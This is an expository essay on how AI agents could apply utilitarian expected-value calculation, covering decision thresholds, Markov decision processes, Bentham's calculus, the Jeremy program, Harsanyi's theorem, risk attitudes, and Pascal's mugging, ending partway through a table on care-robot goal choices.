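# Utilitarian expected-value calculation by AI agents and the conditions it needs

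## The calculation and its two conditions

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known member, counts only gains and losses in welfare, meaning how well individuals' lives go, and adds everyone's welfare into a single total. A computer program or a robot could in principle apply the theory by arithmetic. It would list the actions open to it, predict what might follow from each, put a number on the good or harm to everyone affected, and weight each number by its probability. It would then add up the weighted numbers to get each action's expected value and take the action with the highest. The computer scientist Gips (1991) described a machine of roughly this kind in *Towards the Ethical Robot*. The usual account of such machines attaches two conditions, that the agent has a clear goal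 and that it has full access to the current state of its environment.

### Utilitarianism and its parts

An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats classic utilitarianism as a combination of many distinct claims. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) builds the theory from three. Welfarism is the claim that only welfare makes a state of affairs better or worse. Sum-ranking adds that only total welfare matters, however unevenly people share it. Act consequentialism is the claim that an act is right exactly when none of the agent's other options would have had better consequences. Together they give act utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative produces more total welfare. A designer can change one of these claims and keep the others. For example, an agent that ranked outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person would still predict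 and compare consequences, but it would no longer be utilitarian.

The total includes the welfare of every being capable of it, at any distance and at any time. Nothing else counts in itself, so a broken promise or a broken law matters only through its effects on somebody's welfare. The maximum is relative to the agent's options. If seven acts are open to an agent, Eggleston has us imagine the seven worlds that would result and rank them by total welfare. The act that leads to the top world is obligatory, and if several worlds tie for the top, any of the acts that lead to them is right. The agent only has to find the best of the seven, which is a much smaller task than bringing about the best world imaginable.

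In rule utilitarianism, the best system of rules is the one that would produce the most welfare if people generally accepted it, and an act is right exactly when that system allows it. Act and rule utilitarianism can give different answers, as in a case from W. D. Ross that Eggleston recounts. Keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would let the agent do 1,001 units of good for B. An act utilitarian who has counted every effect must break the promise. Ross thought this absurd, and a rule utilitarian can agree with him, because people gain a great deal from a general practice of keeping promises. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) found that nearly all the consequentialist moral machines built by then used the act version.

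### A criterion or a way of deciding

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguished what makes an act right from how an agent should choose, in reply to critics who rejected the theory because people have trouble applying it. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), a Polish-language essay by the same philosopher, lays out the critics' case in detail. They argue that anyone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has in effect chosen to leave him. They also argue that calculating is itself an act, so an agent with options A and B must also consider C, calculating, and then D, thinking about A, B and C, and so on without end. The essay also discusses Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. He expects nearly everyone to comply,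 concludes that a little extra gas for him will not affect the war, and heats his room to 70°F, but the country would lose the war if everyone reasoned that way.

Bales replies that these objections may all be correct without counting against act utilitarianism. They apply to one decision procedure, which is to estimate and compare the probable consequences of each alternative. Act utilitarianism, as usually formulated, is a criterion of rightness, meaning that it identifies the property that right acts share. An agent might meet that criterion more often by following habits or rules of thumb than by calculating. Bales points out that nobody rejects Newton's laws on the ground that a person in a burning building would die if they stopped to compute their own mass before jumping.

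The reply works as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't give the agent a method for deciding what to do. Many utilitarians therefore recommend whichever procedure would produce the most welfare if the agent used it. Eggleston thinks that for most people this is probably something close to common-sense morality, because constant calculation would be slow, tempt people to settle every doubt in their own favour, and weaken coordination and trust. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

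These are largely arguments about human beings, and a machine might differ. An agent that runs the expected-value calculation before every act uses the utilitarian criterion as its decision procedure. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes this combination as the simplest and most obvious version of act-consequentialism. Gips thought that a robot could calculate this way consistently, though hardly any human could. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, suggests that artificial agents should be free of the human tendency to bend moral reasoning under stress. The other objections apply fairly well to machines too. A robot that needs ten minutes to compare its options also lets the man drown, and a group of robots that must guess one another's choices is in the same position as the Frenchman.

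### The formula

Let *a* stand for an action, *s* for the current state of the environment and *o* for an outcome, meaning everything that follows from the action and counts in judging it. The expected value of an action is

EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, s) × U(o)

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. P(o | a, s) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a* in state *s*. U is the utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent maximises expected value because it has to act before it can know which outcome will occur.

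To do the calculation, the agent needs a description of the situation (*s*), a way to generate possible actions (*a*), a way to predict what each action would lead to (P), and a way to judge how good the result would be (U). Gips listed the same four requirements for his robot. The calculation also requires finding the largest sum, which is trivial for two actions but can be infeasible for long plans.

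Most of this machinery is morally neutral. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) defines a utility function simply as a numerical score for every state, and has a rational agent maximise its expected value when it lacks certainty. The score could be anything. In one example from Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, it is a vehicle's fuel economy. What makes an agent utilitarian is the content of U. Gips writes the general form as

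U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the welfare of person *i* in the outcome and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian weights everybody equally. Gips concluded that the "ethical" component of the system lies in this evaluation, though he conceded that predicting the effects of an action would be extremely difficult to program.

### A care robot decides whether to call

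Suppose a care robot finds a person lying still who may be asleep or ill. Given the robot's evidence, the probability of illness is 0.2. The robot can call an ambulance or wait. A needless call reduces total welfare by 2 units, counting everyone it affects, such as the person it wakes, the crew, and perhaps a patient elsewhere who waits longer. Failing to call for someone who is ill reduces total welfare by 18 units.

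| | Person is ill (0.2) | Person is well (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0 | 2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Wait | 18 | 0 | 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 |

Calling has the lower expected cost, so the robot calls. A cost is a negative utility, so the lowest expected cost is the highest expected value. The zeros leave out the harm that illness does even when help comes at once, because that harm is the same whichever action the robot takes. Including it would raise both expected costs equally and leave the gap between them at 2 units.

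The robot calls even though the person is probably fine. If it instead assumed the most likely state, "asleep", and acted on that, it would wait, and its expected loss would be more than twice as high. Over 100 such cases, with 20 people ill and 80 well, calling every time leads to a total loss of 160 units, and waiting every time leads to 360.

The choice changes at the probability where the two expected costs are equal. If *p* is the probability of illness, calling costs (1 − p) × 2 and waiting costs p × 18, and these meet at

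p = 2 / (2 + 18) = 0.1

This is the decision threshold, the probability above which the robot should call rather than wait. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both would not change it. The robot does not need a precise probability, because 0.15, 0.2 and 0.6 all lead to the same decision.

The example also shows the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Bales defended the version of act utilitarianism on which an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right. By that standard, the robot's call is wrong if the person turns out to be asleep, even though the robot chose it by a sound procedure. The robot's designer could also work out the threshold beforehand and give it the rule "call if the probability of illness is above 0.1". The robot would then act exactly as one that calculates on the spot.

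### Sequences of actions

One call is a single choice, and most agents face a string of them, where each action changes the situation in which they take the next. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* treats an action as something that turns one state into another, so that a plan is a chain of such changes. The standard model of the problem, the Markov decision process or MDP, allows for chance at every link. It has five parts:

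- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state *s′* from the current state and action;
- a reward, a number the agent receives at each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come.

A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. For the care robot a very small policy would be "if the person is ill, call; if the person is well, wait". The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and it satisfies

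V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. As in the earlier formula, the agent weights values by their probabilities and takes the maximum, but the value of each next state now includes everything the agent can achieve from there.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent with full access to the current state doesn't need a memory. If it matters that the person fell an hour ago, the description of the state must include when the fall happened.

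An MDP is utilitarian only if its rewards add up to welfare, and a discount factor (γ) below 1 can prevent that by giving later welfare less weight. Act utilitarianism counts welfare equally whenever it occurs. Suppose the 18 units of harm from a missed illness consist of 6 units in each of three hours. Discounting at γ = 0.5 per hour reduces the total to 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5, and the threshold for calling rises from 0.1 to 2/12.5, or 0.16. Because of this discounting, a robot facing a probability of 0.13 would leave the person on the floor instead of calling. Its designer may have chosen γ for mathematical convenience.

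### Where the two conditions enter

A clear goal here means a utility function, the U in the formula, specified well enough to rank the available actions. Adewumi and colleagues distinguish goal-based agents, which plan their way to a target, from utility-based agents, which score the possible actions and take the one with the greatest benefit. A robot given only the goal "Keep the person safe" cannot determine whether a one-in-five chance of illness justifies a call that is probably needless. It also needs the losses of 2 and 18, which set the threshold to compare that probability with.

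Full state access means that the agent observes the whole current state, and observes it accurately. Adewumi and colleagues call an environment of this kind "accessible" and note that it makes agents easier to build. The condition enters at *s*, which the first formula takes as known. The care robot does not know *s*, since whether the person is ill is part of the state. What it did in the example was to average over the states it might be in:

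EV(a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₒ P(o | a, s) × U(o)

where b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, here 0.2 for "ill" and 0.8 for "well". *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) uses an average of the same kind, over the states the world could be in given what the system knows. With full state access one of these probabilities is 1, the rest are 0, and the longer formula shrinks back to the short one. The robot would then call for the ill and let the sleepers sleep, at no cost in either case.

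Bench-Capon comes close to stating the two conditions together. He argues that consequentialist agents suit problems like chess, which are well defined and offer complete information. Outside such games, knowledge of the state is "invariably incomplete and uncertain", and he expects the agents to make misjudgements. To analyse moral problems mathematically, Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the related assumption that they have clearly defined initial conditions and goals. He grants that this may do little justice to the problems agents face in the real world.

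Bench-Capon's description of chess includes more than the two conditions of a clear goal and full state access, however. The players also know every legal move and the position it leads to, and each can safely assume that the other is trying to win. In the formula, that knowledge belongs to the list of actions and to P, and the two conditions don't supply it. Even with all of this knowledge, a chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end.

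Whether each condition is necessary, sufficient or neither depends on what it means for the calculation to work. It could mean only that the agent can rank its actions, that it picks the best action on the evidence it has, or that it picks the action that will in fact turn out best. The care robot met the first two standards without full state access, but it failed the third in four cases out of five.

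## Turning outcomes into one number

The utility function has to combine all of an action's effects on everyone into a single number. Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its classic form, described a procedure for this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Two centuries later, a program called Jeremy carried out a simplified version of it. Both rest on assumptions about how to measure welfare and compare it between people, and economists and philosophers still disagree about what could justify those assumptions.

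### Bentham's calculus

Bentham held that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that make a life go well. He thought the value of a pleasure to the person who has it depends on how intense and certain it is, how long it lasts and how soon it comes. Someone judging an act must also consider the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures, which he called its fecundity, and the chance that it won't lead to pains, which he called its purity. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people the act affects.

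Bentham's procedure starts with one of the people whose interests the act affects most directly. The calculator adds up the pleasures and pains the act produces for that person, both first and later, and takes the balance. The calculator then repeats these steps for every other person affected, adds up the good balances and the bad ones separately, and compares the two totals. Bentham wanted people to keep this procedure in view, though he did not expect them to carry it out in full before every moral judgment. He thought their reasoning would become more exact the more closely it followed the procedure.

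Most of Bentham's list fits easily into the expected-value formula. Certainty is the probability P. Fecundity and purity concern later pleasures and pains, which the sum already includes, and extent is the number of people in the sum. Nearness in time is harder to fit. If a distant pleasure is worth less only because it may never arrive, certainty already accounts for that. If it is worth less simply because it is distant, nearness works like a discount factor below 1, which act utilitarianism rules out. Bentham defended his list by pointing out that people value a landed estate more the longer, the more surely and the sooner they will have it. That is good evidence about how people weigh their own prospects, but it doesn't show how to weigh one person's pleasure against another's.

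### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program Jeremy works. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods. The user repeats this for every person and every action. Jeremy converts the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

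Duration is missing from these inputs. With duration restored, the total for an action is

net pleasure = Σ intensity × duration × probability

where the sum runs over everyone affected. Suppose that option A would very probably give one person three hours of intense pleasure, at the price of a fair chance of two mildly unpleasant hours for somebody else. Option B offers the first person the same pleasure at a lower probability and leaves the second person alone.

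| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 × 3 hours × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 2 hours × 0.5 = −1 | 3.8 |
| Option B | 2 × 3 hours × 0.5 = 3 | 0 | 3 |

Option A wins if person 2's bad hours have an intensity of −1, but at −2 its score falls to 2.8 and B wins. The options tie at −1.8, so the result depends on whether person 2's discomfort is more or less than nine-tenths as strong as person 1's pleasure. The program cannot check this. It relies on the user to apply "somewhat displeasurable" consistently to a stoic and to someone who complains often.

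Jeremy's scale is also bounded, which affects its advice. Agony can score no lower than −2, so an action that is very likely to cause one person agony contributes −1.6. If the same action is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for three other people, they contribute 2.4, and the action scores higher than doing nothing. Likelihood has a lower limit too, so a one-in-a-million risk has to be entered as "not very likely", which the program treats as one in five.

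Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine with the same data a human would need can follow this theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better, because it can do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. Majot and Yampolskiy, in *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, also consider Bentham's method a candidate for artificial agents because they see it as already a kind of moral mathematics. But in Jeremy, the user lists the options, predicts their effects and compares the people, and the program does only the multiplication and addition, which people never found difficult.

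### From choices to numbers

Jeremy assumes that "very pleasurable" is worth exactly twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable". In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such ratios from an agent's preferences. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and required four things of them:

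- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a given chance of L, with N otherwise, is better than the same chance of M, with N otherwise.

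They proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, a function u can assign every outcome a number so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected u.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. An analyst gives full recovery from an illness the value 1 and death the value 0, then asks a patient what chance of recovery would make her indifferent between living with a permanent limp and taking a gamble that ends in either full recovery or death. If she answers 0.95, the limp gets the value 0.95. The step from death to the limp is then 19 times as large as the step from the limp to full health. On a scale from −100 to 100, the limp would be at 90, but the ratio would still be 19. The theorem fixes the numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

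The theorem leaves open what the agent prefers, so even a sadist can satisfy all four axioms. Whether language models satisfy them is an empirical question. The theorem also derives its numbers from preferences, so it gives no reason to maximise the expected value of a quantity already measured in some other way. The most important limit for a utilitarian is that each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Adding the patient's number to her neighbour's therefore makes no more sense than adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit.

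### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum but never explained why. One alternative is to give extra weight to people who are badly off before adding. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves points out the missing justification and examines the economist John Harsanyi's claim, made from the 1950s onwards, to have provided it.

In Greaves's version, Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. It makes three assumptions. First, lotteries can be ranked by how good they are for each person, and each of these rankings obeys the axioms of expected utility. Second, lotteries can be ranked by how good they are overall, and this ranking obeys the same axioms. Third, the Pareto condition holds: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is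 also better for somebody, it is better overall. It follows that, with suitable units for each person's utility scale, the overall ranking is the ranking by the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The sum follows from the assumptions, although none of them involves addition. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give that person. The overall value must also be halfway, because the overall ranking obeys the axioms too. With a biased coin, both are weighted averages instead, with the same weights. A function that behaves this way for every mixture has to be linear, which means it multiplies each person's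 utility by a constant and adds the results. The Pareto condition makes the constants positive, so each can be set to 1 by changing the units of that person's utility scale.

In Harsanyi's second argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, an imagined person ranks states of society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. This leads to the same sum. John Rawls put people in a similar state of ignorance and concluded that they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off. Their answers differ largely because Harsanyi kept to standard decision theory.

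#### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's proof was about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and showed nothing about welfare. Suppose that a person's welfare is w, but that one prospect is better for her than another if it has a higher expected value of √w. A certain welfare of 36 is then better for her than an even chance of 100 or 0, since √36 is 6 and half of √100 is 5. Take two such people and two outcomes. In the first outcome, one person has a welfare of 100 and the other has 0. In the second, each has 36. Total welfare is 100 in the first and 72 in the second, so a utilitarian would pick the first. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities add up to 10 in the first and 12 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the second outcome higher.

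Weymark (2005), who had put Sen's criticism into formal terms, explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that it rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal. On this view, the theory's numbers give only a ranking, while a utilitarian needs cardinal numbers, whose differences have meaning. Weymark accepts that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he still finds fault with their proposal. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen formally by adding assumptions to the Aggregation Theorem until its conclusion supports a utilitarian reading, which gives critics more assumptions to reject.

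Greaves, who calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", takes Harsanyi's side for a different reason. Sen's example assumes that the steps in w have definite sizes independent of risk. Greaves tentatively claims that words like "well-being" were somewhat indeterminate before decision theory, in that several scales fitted their usage equally well. She thinks it was reasonable for Harsanyi to choose one of these scales and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it.

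Even if she is right that the question is semantic, the designer of an agent still has to choose a welfare scale to decide between an outcome of 100 and 0 and one of 36 each. If the designer infers welfare from people's choices under risk, the scale will include those people's caution, and the agent will favour more equal outcomes. A scale based on reports of how people feel may give the opposite answer.

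#### Comparing people

Greaves fully accepts a second objection, that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism because each person's scale has its own unit. Weighted utilitarianism multiplies each person's welfare by a constant and adds up the results to get overall value, and the constants need not be equal. In the table for Jeremy, counting person 2's discomfort at twice its stated size amounts to doubling that person's weight, and it reverses the decision. Facts about either person's preferences can't show that the weight should be one rather than two, because doubling all of someone's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged.

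One remedy adds an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's positions makes no overall difference. This makes the weights equal, but the axiom can apply only if there is already a way to tell when two people are equally well off. Another remedy rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1. A program could do this easily, without any insight into people's minds. But if the only outcomes listed are two soups for one person and life or death for another, the gap between the soups becomes as large as the gap between life and death. Adding unlikely outcomes, such as the first person's death, would shrink the gap between the soups, but the weights would then depend on which unlikely outcomes the designer includes.

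A rough comparison may be enough in practice. We can tell that a broken leg is worse for one person than a short wait is for another without an exact exchange rate, and the care robot's decision changed only when the ratio of the losses crossed a threshold. The exact rate can determine the decision when the totals are close, as they are in the table.

### Jill's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that shows why an agent should maximise expected rather than actual value. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B would cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and on Jill's evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. If she gives him nothing, the complaint will become incurable. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 8, no treatment 0 and death −1,000.

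| | Expected value | Chance of being the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495 | 0.5 |
| Drug B | 8 | 0 |
| Drug C | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495 | 0.5 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give drug B, even though she knows it is not the best option. Either A or C would cure John completely, but the other would kill him. An agent that picked whatever was most likely to be best would choose between A and C at random and kill half of its patients. Maximizing expected value avoids this because it also takes into account how much is lost if the choice turns out badly.

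PhilPapers' *objective and subjective consequentialism* distinguishes two theories that imply different answers in this case. On the objective version, which Bales defended, the right act is to give whichever drug would in fact cure John. On the subjective version, rightness depends on Jill's evidence, so B is right. Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, accept the objective answer even here. They can still advise Jill to use expected value as a decision procedure, but in this case that procedure is certain to produce a wrong act. If the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about what an untaken option would have led to, and then even the objective version must rely on probabilities.

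The case shows that probabilities and stakes both matter, but it doesn't show that the agent should multiply them and add the results. A common argument for the expected-value formula is that when an agent makes many independent choices with moderate stakes, its average result comes close to the expected value, as it would over 100 calls by the care robot. This argument gives little support for using the formula when a choice comes only once or when a rare event carries most of the value. The justification then depends on the axioms, especially the independence axiom.

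### Risk

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. The entries are prizes in millions of dollars.

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose the certain million from the first two gambles but the chance of five million from the last two. The two gambles in each pair differ only in the last two columns, and these columns are the same in both pairs, so independence requires people to choose the safe gamble in both pairs or the risky one in both. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring Safe 1 implies that 0.11 × u(1) is greater than 0.10 × u(5), and preferring Risky 2 implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to money can produce both preferences, however quickly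 the value of extra money falls.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people who choose in this way may be rational. In her theory, an agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. For this cautious agent, if the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, Safe 1 scores 1 and Risky 1 scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent takes the safe option. In the second pair, Safe 2 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and Risky 2 scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so it takes the risk, as many people do.

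This kind of caution is different from the diminishing value of money, where a second million adds less to its owner's welfare than the first. Expected-value calculation already accounts for that, because U measures welfare, not money. But a utilitarian agent is neutral about risk in welfare itself, so it treats an even chance of 200 units of welfare or none as exactly as good as a certain 100. Buchak's theory allows a rational agent to prefer the certain 100.

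An agent that follows Buchak may abandon its own plans. Suppose the cautious agent can wait to make the first choice until it learns whether the 89% event has happened. If the event hasn't happened, the agent faces one million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of five million. The gamble now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the certain million. The agent had planned to take the million but now prefers the gamble, even though its plan had already allowed for this possibility. It might even pay in advance to prevent itself from choosing later.

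Caution also lowers total welfare when an agent makes the same choice many times. The agent with r(p) = p² prefers 1 unit of welfare for certain to an even chance of 3, because the gamble scores only 0.75. After 1,000 independent choices, it has 1,000 units, while an agent that gambled every time would have about 1,500 and almost certainly more than 1,350. The cautious agent could avoid this loss by judging the whole series as one large gamble, but it would need to know in advance which choices belong to the series.

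Martin Peterson has proposed treating risk as a separate moral dimension, so that an agent wouldn't have to include it in the number for each outcome. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, argue that this proposal solves none of the problems they find in ordinary consequentialism. An agent with several dimensions also still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for combining the dimensions or for choosing an action when they conflict.

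### Who gets the welfare

Total welfare doesn't depend on how it is distributed. Robert Nozick illustrated this in 1974 with the utility monster, a creature that gets far more welfare from any resource than people do. Suppose there are 100 rations and 100 people. Each person gains 1 unit from a ration and loses 5 by going without, while the monster gains 10 from every ration, however many it has already eaten. Giving each person one ration produces 100 units. Giving them all to the monster produces 1,000 − 500 = 500 units, so a utilitarian agent would give the monster every ration.

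Utilitarians usually reply that human beings aren't like this. People benefit less from each additional unit of food or money, so maximising the total normally means giving to those who have least, and a utilitarian agent would often behave like an egalitarian one. But this result depends on a fact about people. Maximising the total would not protect them if the agent met, or wrongly believed it had met, a being whose welfare kept rising as it received more.

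Jeremy happens to avoid this problem because users cannot enter an intensity above 2. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives similar protection. But if one patient really suffers ten times as much as another from the same injury, both methods ignore most of the difference, which a utilitarian wants to count.

Prioritarians apply a function such as the square root to each person's welfare before adding, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. This can save the 100 people from the monster, but it causes a problem under risk. Suppose that only one person is affected, and that she can have either a welfare of 36 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble gives her an expected welfare of 50, and we can suppose that this makes it better for her. An agent that maximises the expected square root scores the certain option at 6 and the gamble at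 5, so it chooses the option that is worse for her, even though nobody else benefits. Harsanyi's theorem implies that some such conflict is unavoidable, because an agent whose overall ranking departs from the sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must break either the Pareto condition or one of the axioms.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the axioms themselves. If an agent has one dose of medicine and two patients who would benefit equally, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose one of them directly. Under expected utility, the coin toss is no better than a direct choice, because one patient is treated either way. A defender of the axioms can count the unfairness as part of the outcome, as a harm to the patient whom the agent passed over. But outcomes then include how they came about, and with enough freedom to redescribe them, almost any pattern of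 choices will satisfy the axioms.

Anderson and colleagues gave up Jeremy's theory because they thought it could violate people's rights. They argue that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and that most ethicists regard this as wrong. Their next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It gives each action separate scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, instead of a single number. A learning algorithm used four cases that ethicists had settled to derive a rule covering all 18 possible cases of the dilemma.

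In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds. Accepting his decision scores 2 for autonomy, and trying again to persuade him scores −1. One clause of the learned rule makes an action preferable whenever its autonomy score is at least 3 higher than the other's, whatever the scores for harm and benefit. The difference here is 3, so the health worker must accept the refusal. Unlike a weighted sum, this clause doesn't let a large enough harm outweigh autonomy. But the method requires ethicists to agree about the cases it learns from, and its scores treat risk crudely. Any action that will "likely" cause severe preventable harm scores −2, whether the probability is 60% or 99%.

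### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Suppose an agent can save 99 people for certain or take a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is 99 for the first option and 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 100 for the second. A utilitarian agent that values each life equally takes the second, even though this almost certainly means that the 99 people die and no one is saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a chance of a large enough good above any certain good, no matter how small the chance is.

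The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version in 2007 that he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if the agent refuses. The agent gives the threat a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being true. If the stranger names 10³⁰ people, the expected loss from refusing is still ten billion lives. The stranger can always name a larger number, so an agent whose disbelief grows more slowly than the numbers will eventually pay. An unbounded utility function can also fail completely. A gamble that saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected value, even though every possible result is finite, because each result adds 1 to the total.

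One reply is to bound the utility function. If saving more than a million lives counts for no more than saving a million, the 1 in 10 billion chance is worth 0.0001 lives and the agent saves the 99. But the agent would also rather save a million people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving a billion, since it scores these options at 1,000,000 and 999,000. A utility function that flattens gradually towards its bound reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the bound applies to the total welfare of the world, the value of rescuing a village also depends on how many people are already living well elsewhere, even those the rescue cannot affect. An agent with a bounded utility function does not maximise expected total welfare, so it is not utilitarian in the strict sense.

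Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero, for instance all those below one in a million, so that the agent gives the mugger nothing. But suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 10 million trips, and taking a shortcut on any trip saves a few seconds but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a pedestrian. Every robot would ignore the risk and take the shortcut, and the fleet would kill five people on average. The rule also depends on how the agent describes outcomes. Suppose a chemical leak is certain to kill exactly one of a city's 10 million residents, each equally likely to be the victim. If the agent lists a separate outcome for each possible victim, it ignores every death because each probability is below the threshold, but if it lists the single outcome "somebody dies", the probability is 1 and the death counts.

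The economist Robin Hanson suggested adjusting the probabilities instead. Few people ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the agent could start from a probability of roughly 1 in N for any claim that N lives depend on its choice. A threat's starting probability would then fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake. But the agent would also doubt such claims when they were true. A program that tracks asteroids and finds one on course for Earth would start with odds of about 8 billion to one against its warning mattering to everybody alive, and would need extraordinarily strong evidence before it acted.

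Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives look worse. One argument for it starts with an option that saves 99 people for certain. Replacing this with an option that would save twice as many people, but with a 1% lower probability of success, looks like an improvement, and the same exchange can be repeated. After about 2,300 exchanges, the probability is below 1 in 10 billion, but if every exchange is an improvement, transitivity makes the last option better than the first. An agent that wants to save the 99 must therefore either give up transitivity or refuse one of the exchanges, rejecting an option that would save twice as many people because its probability of success is 1% lower. An agent with a bounded utility function refuses near the bound, and one that ignores small probabilities refuses at its threshold.

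## What a clear goal has to specify

The utilitarian aim of doing "as much good as possible" is too vague for an agent to calculate with. To rank its actions, the agent needs to know whose welfare counts, how to measure it, over what period, and how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, gives a similar list and warns that designers may settle such questions without noticing. Published guidelines are of limited help. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers on making artificial agents act in line with human values, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) observe that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, which developers then have to interpret.

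### Four choices behind the care robot's numbers

The care robot weighed a loss of 2 for a needless ambulance call against a loss of 18 for a missed illness, so its threshold for calling one was a 0.1 probability of illness. Both losses depend on the answers to all four questions. Some other answers would change the losses enough to reverse the robot's decision at its 0.2 probability of illness.

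| How the designer sets the goal | Needless call | Missed illness | Threshold | Decision at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 18 | 0.10 | Call |
| Only the robot's own patient counts | 0.5 | 18 | 0.03 | Call |
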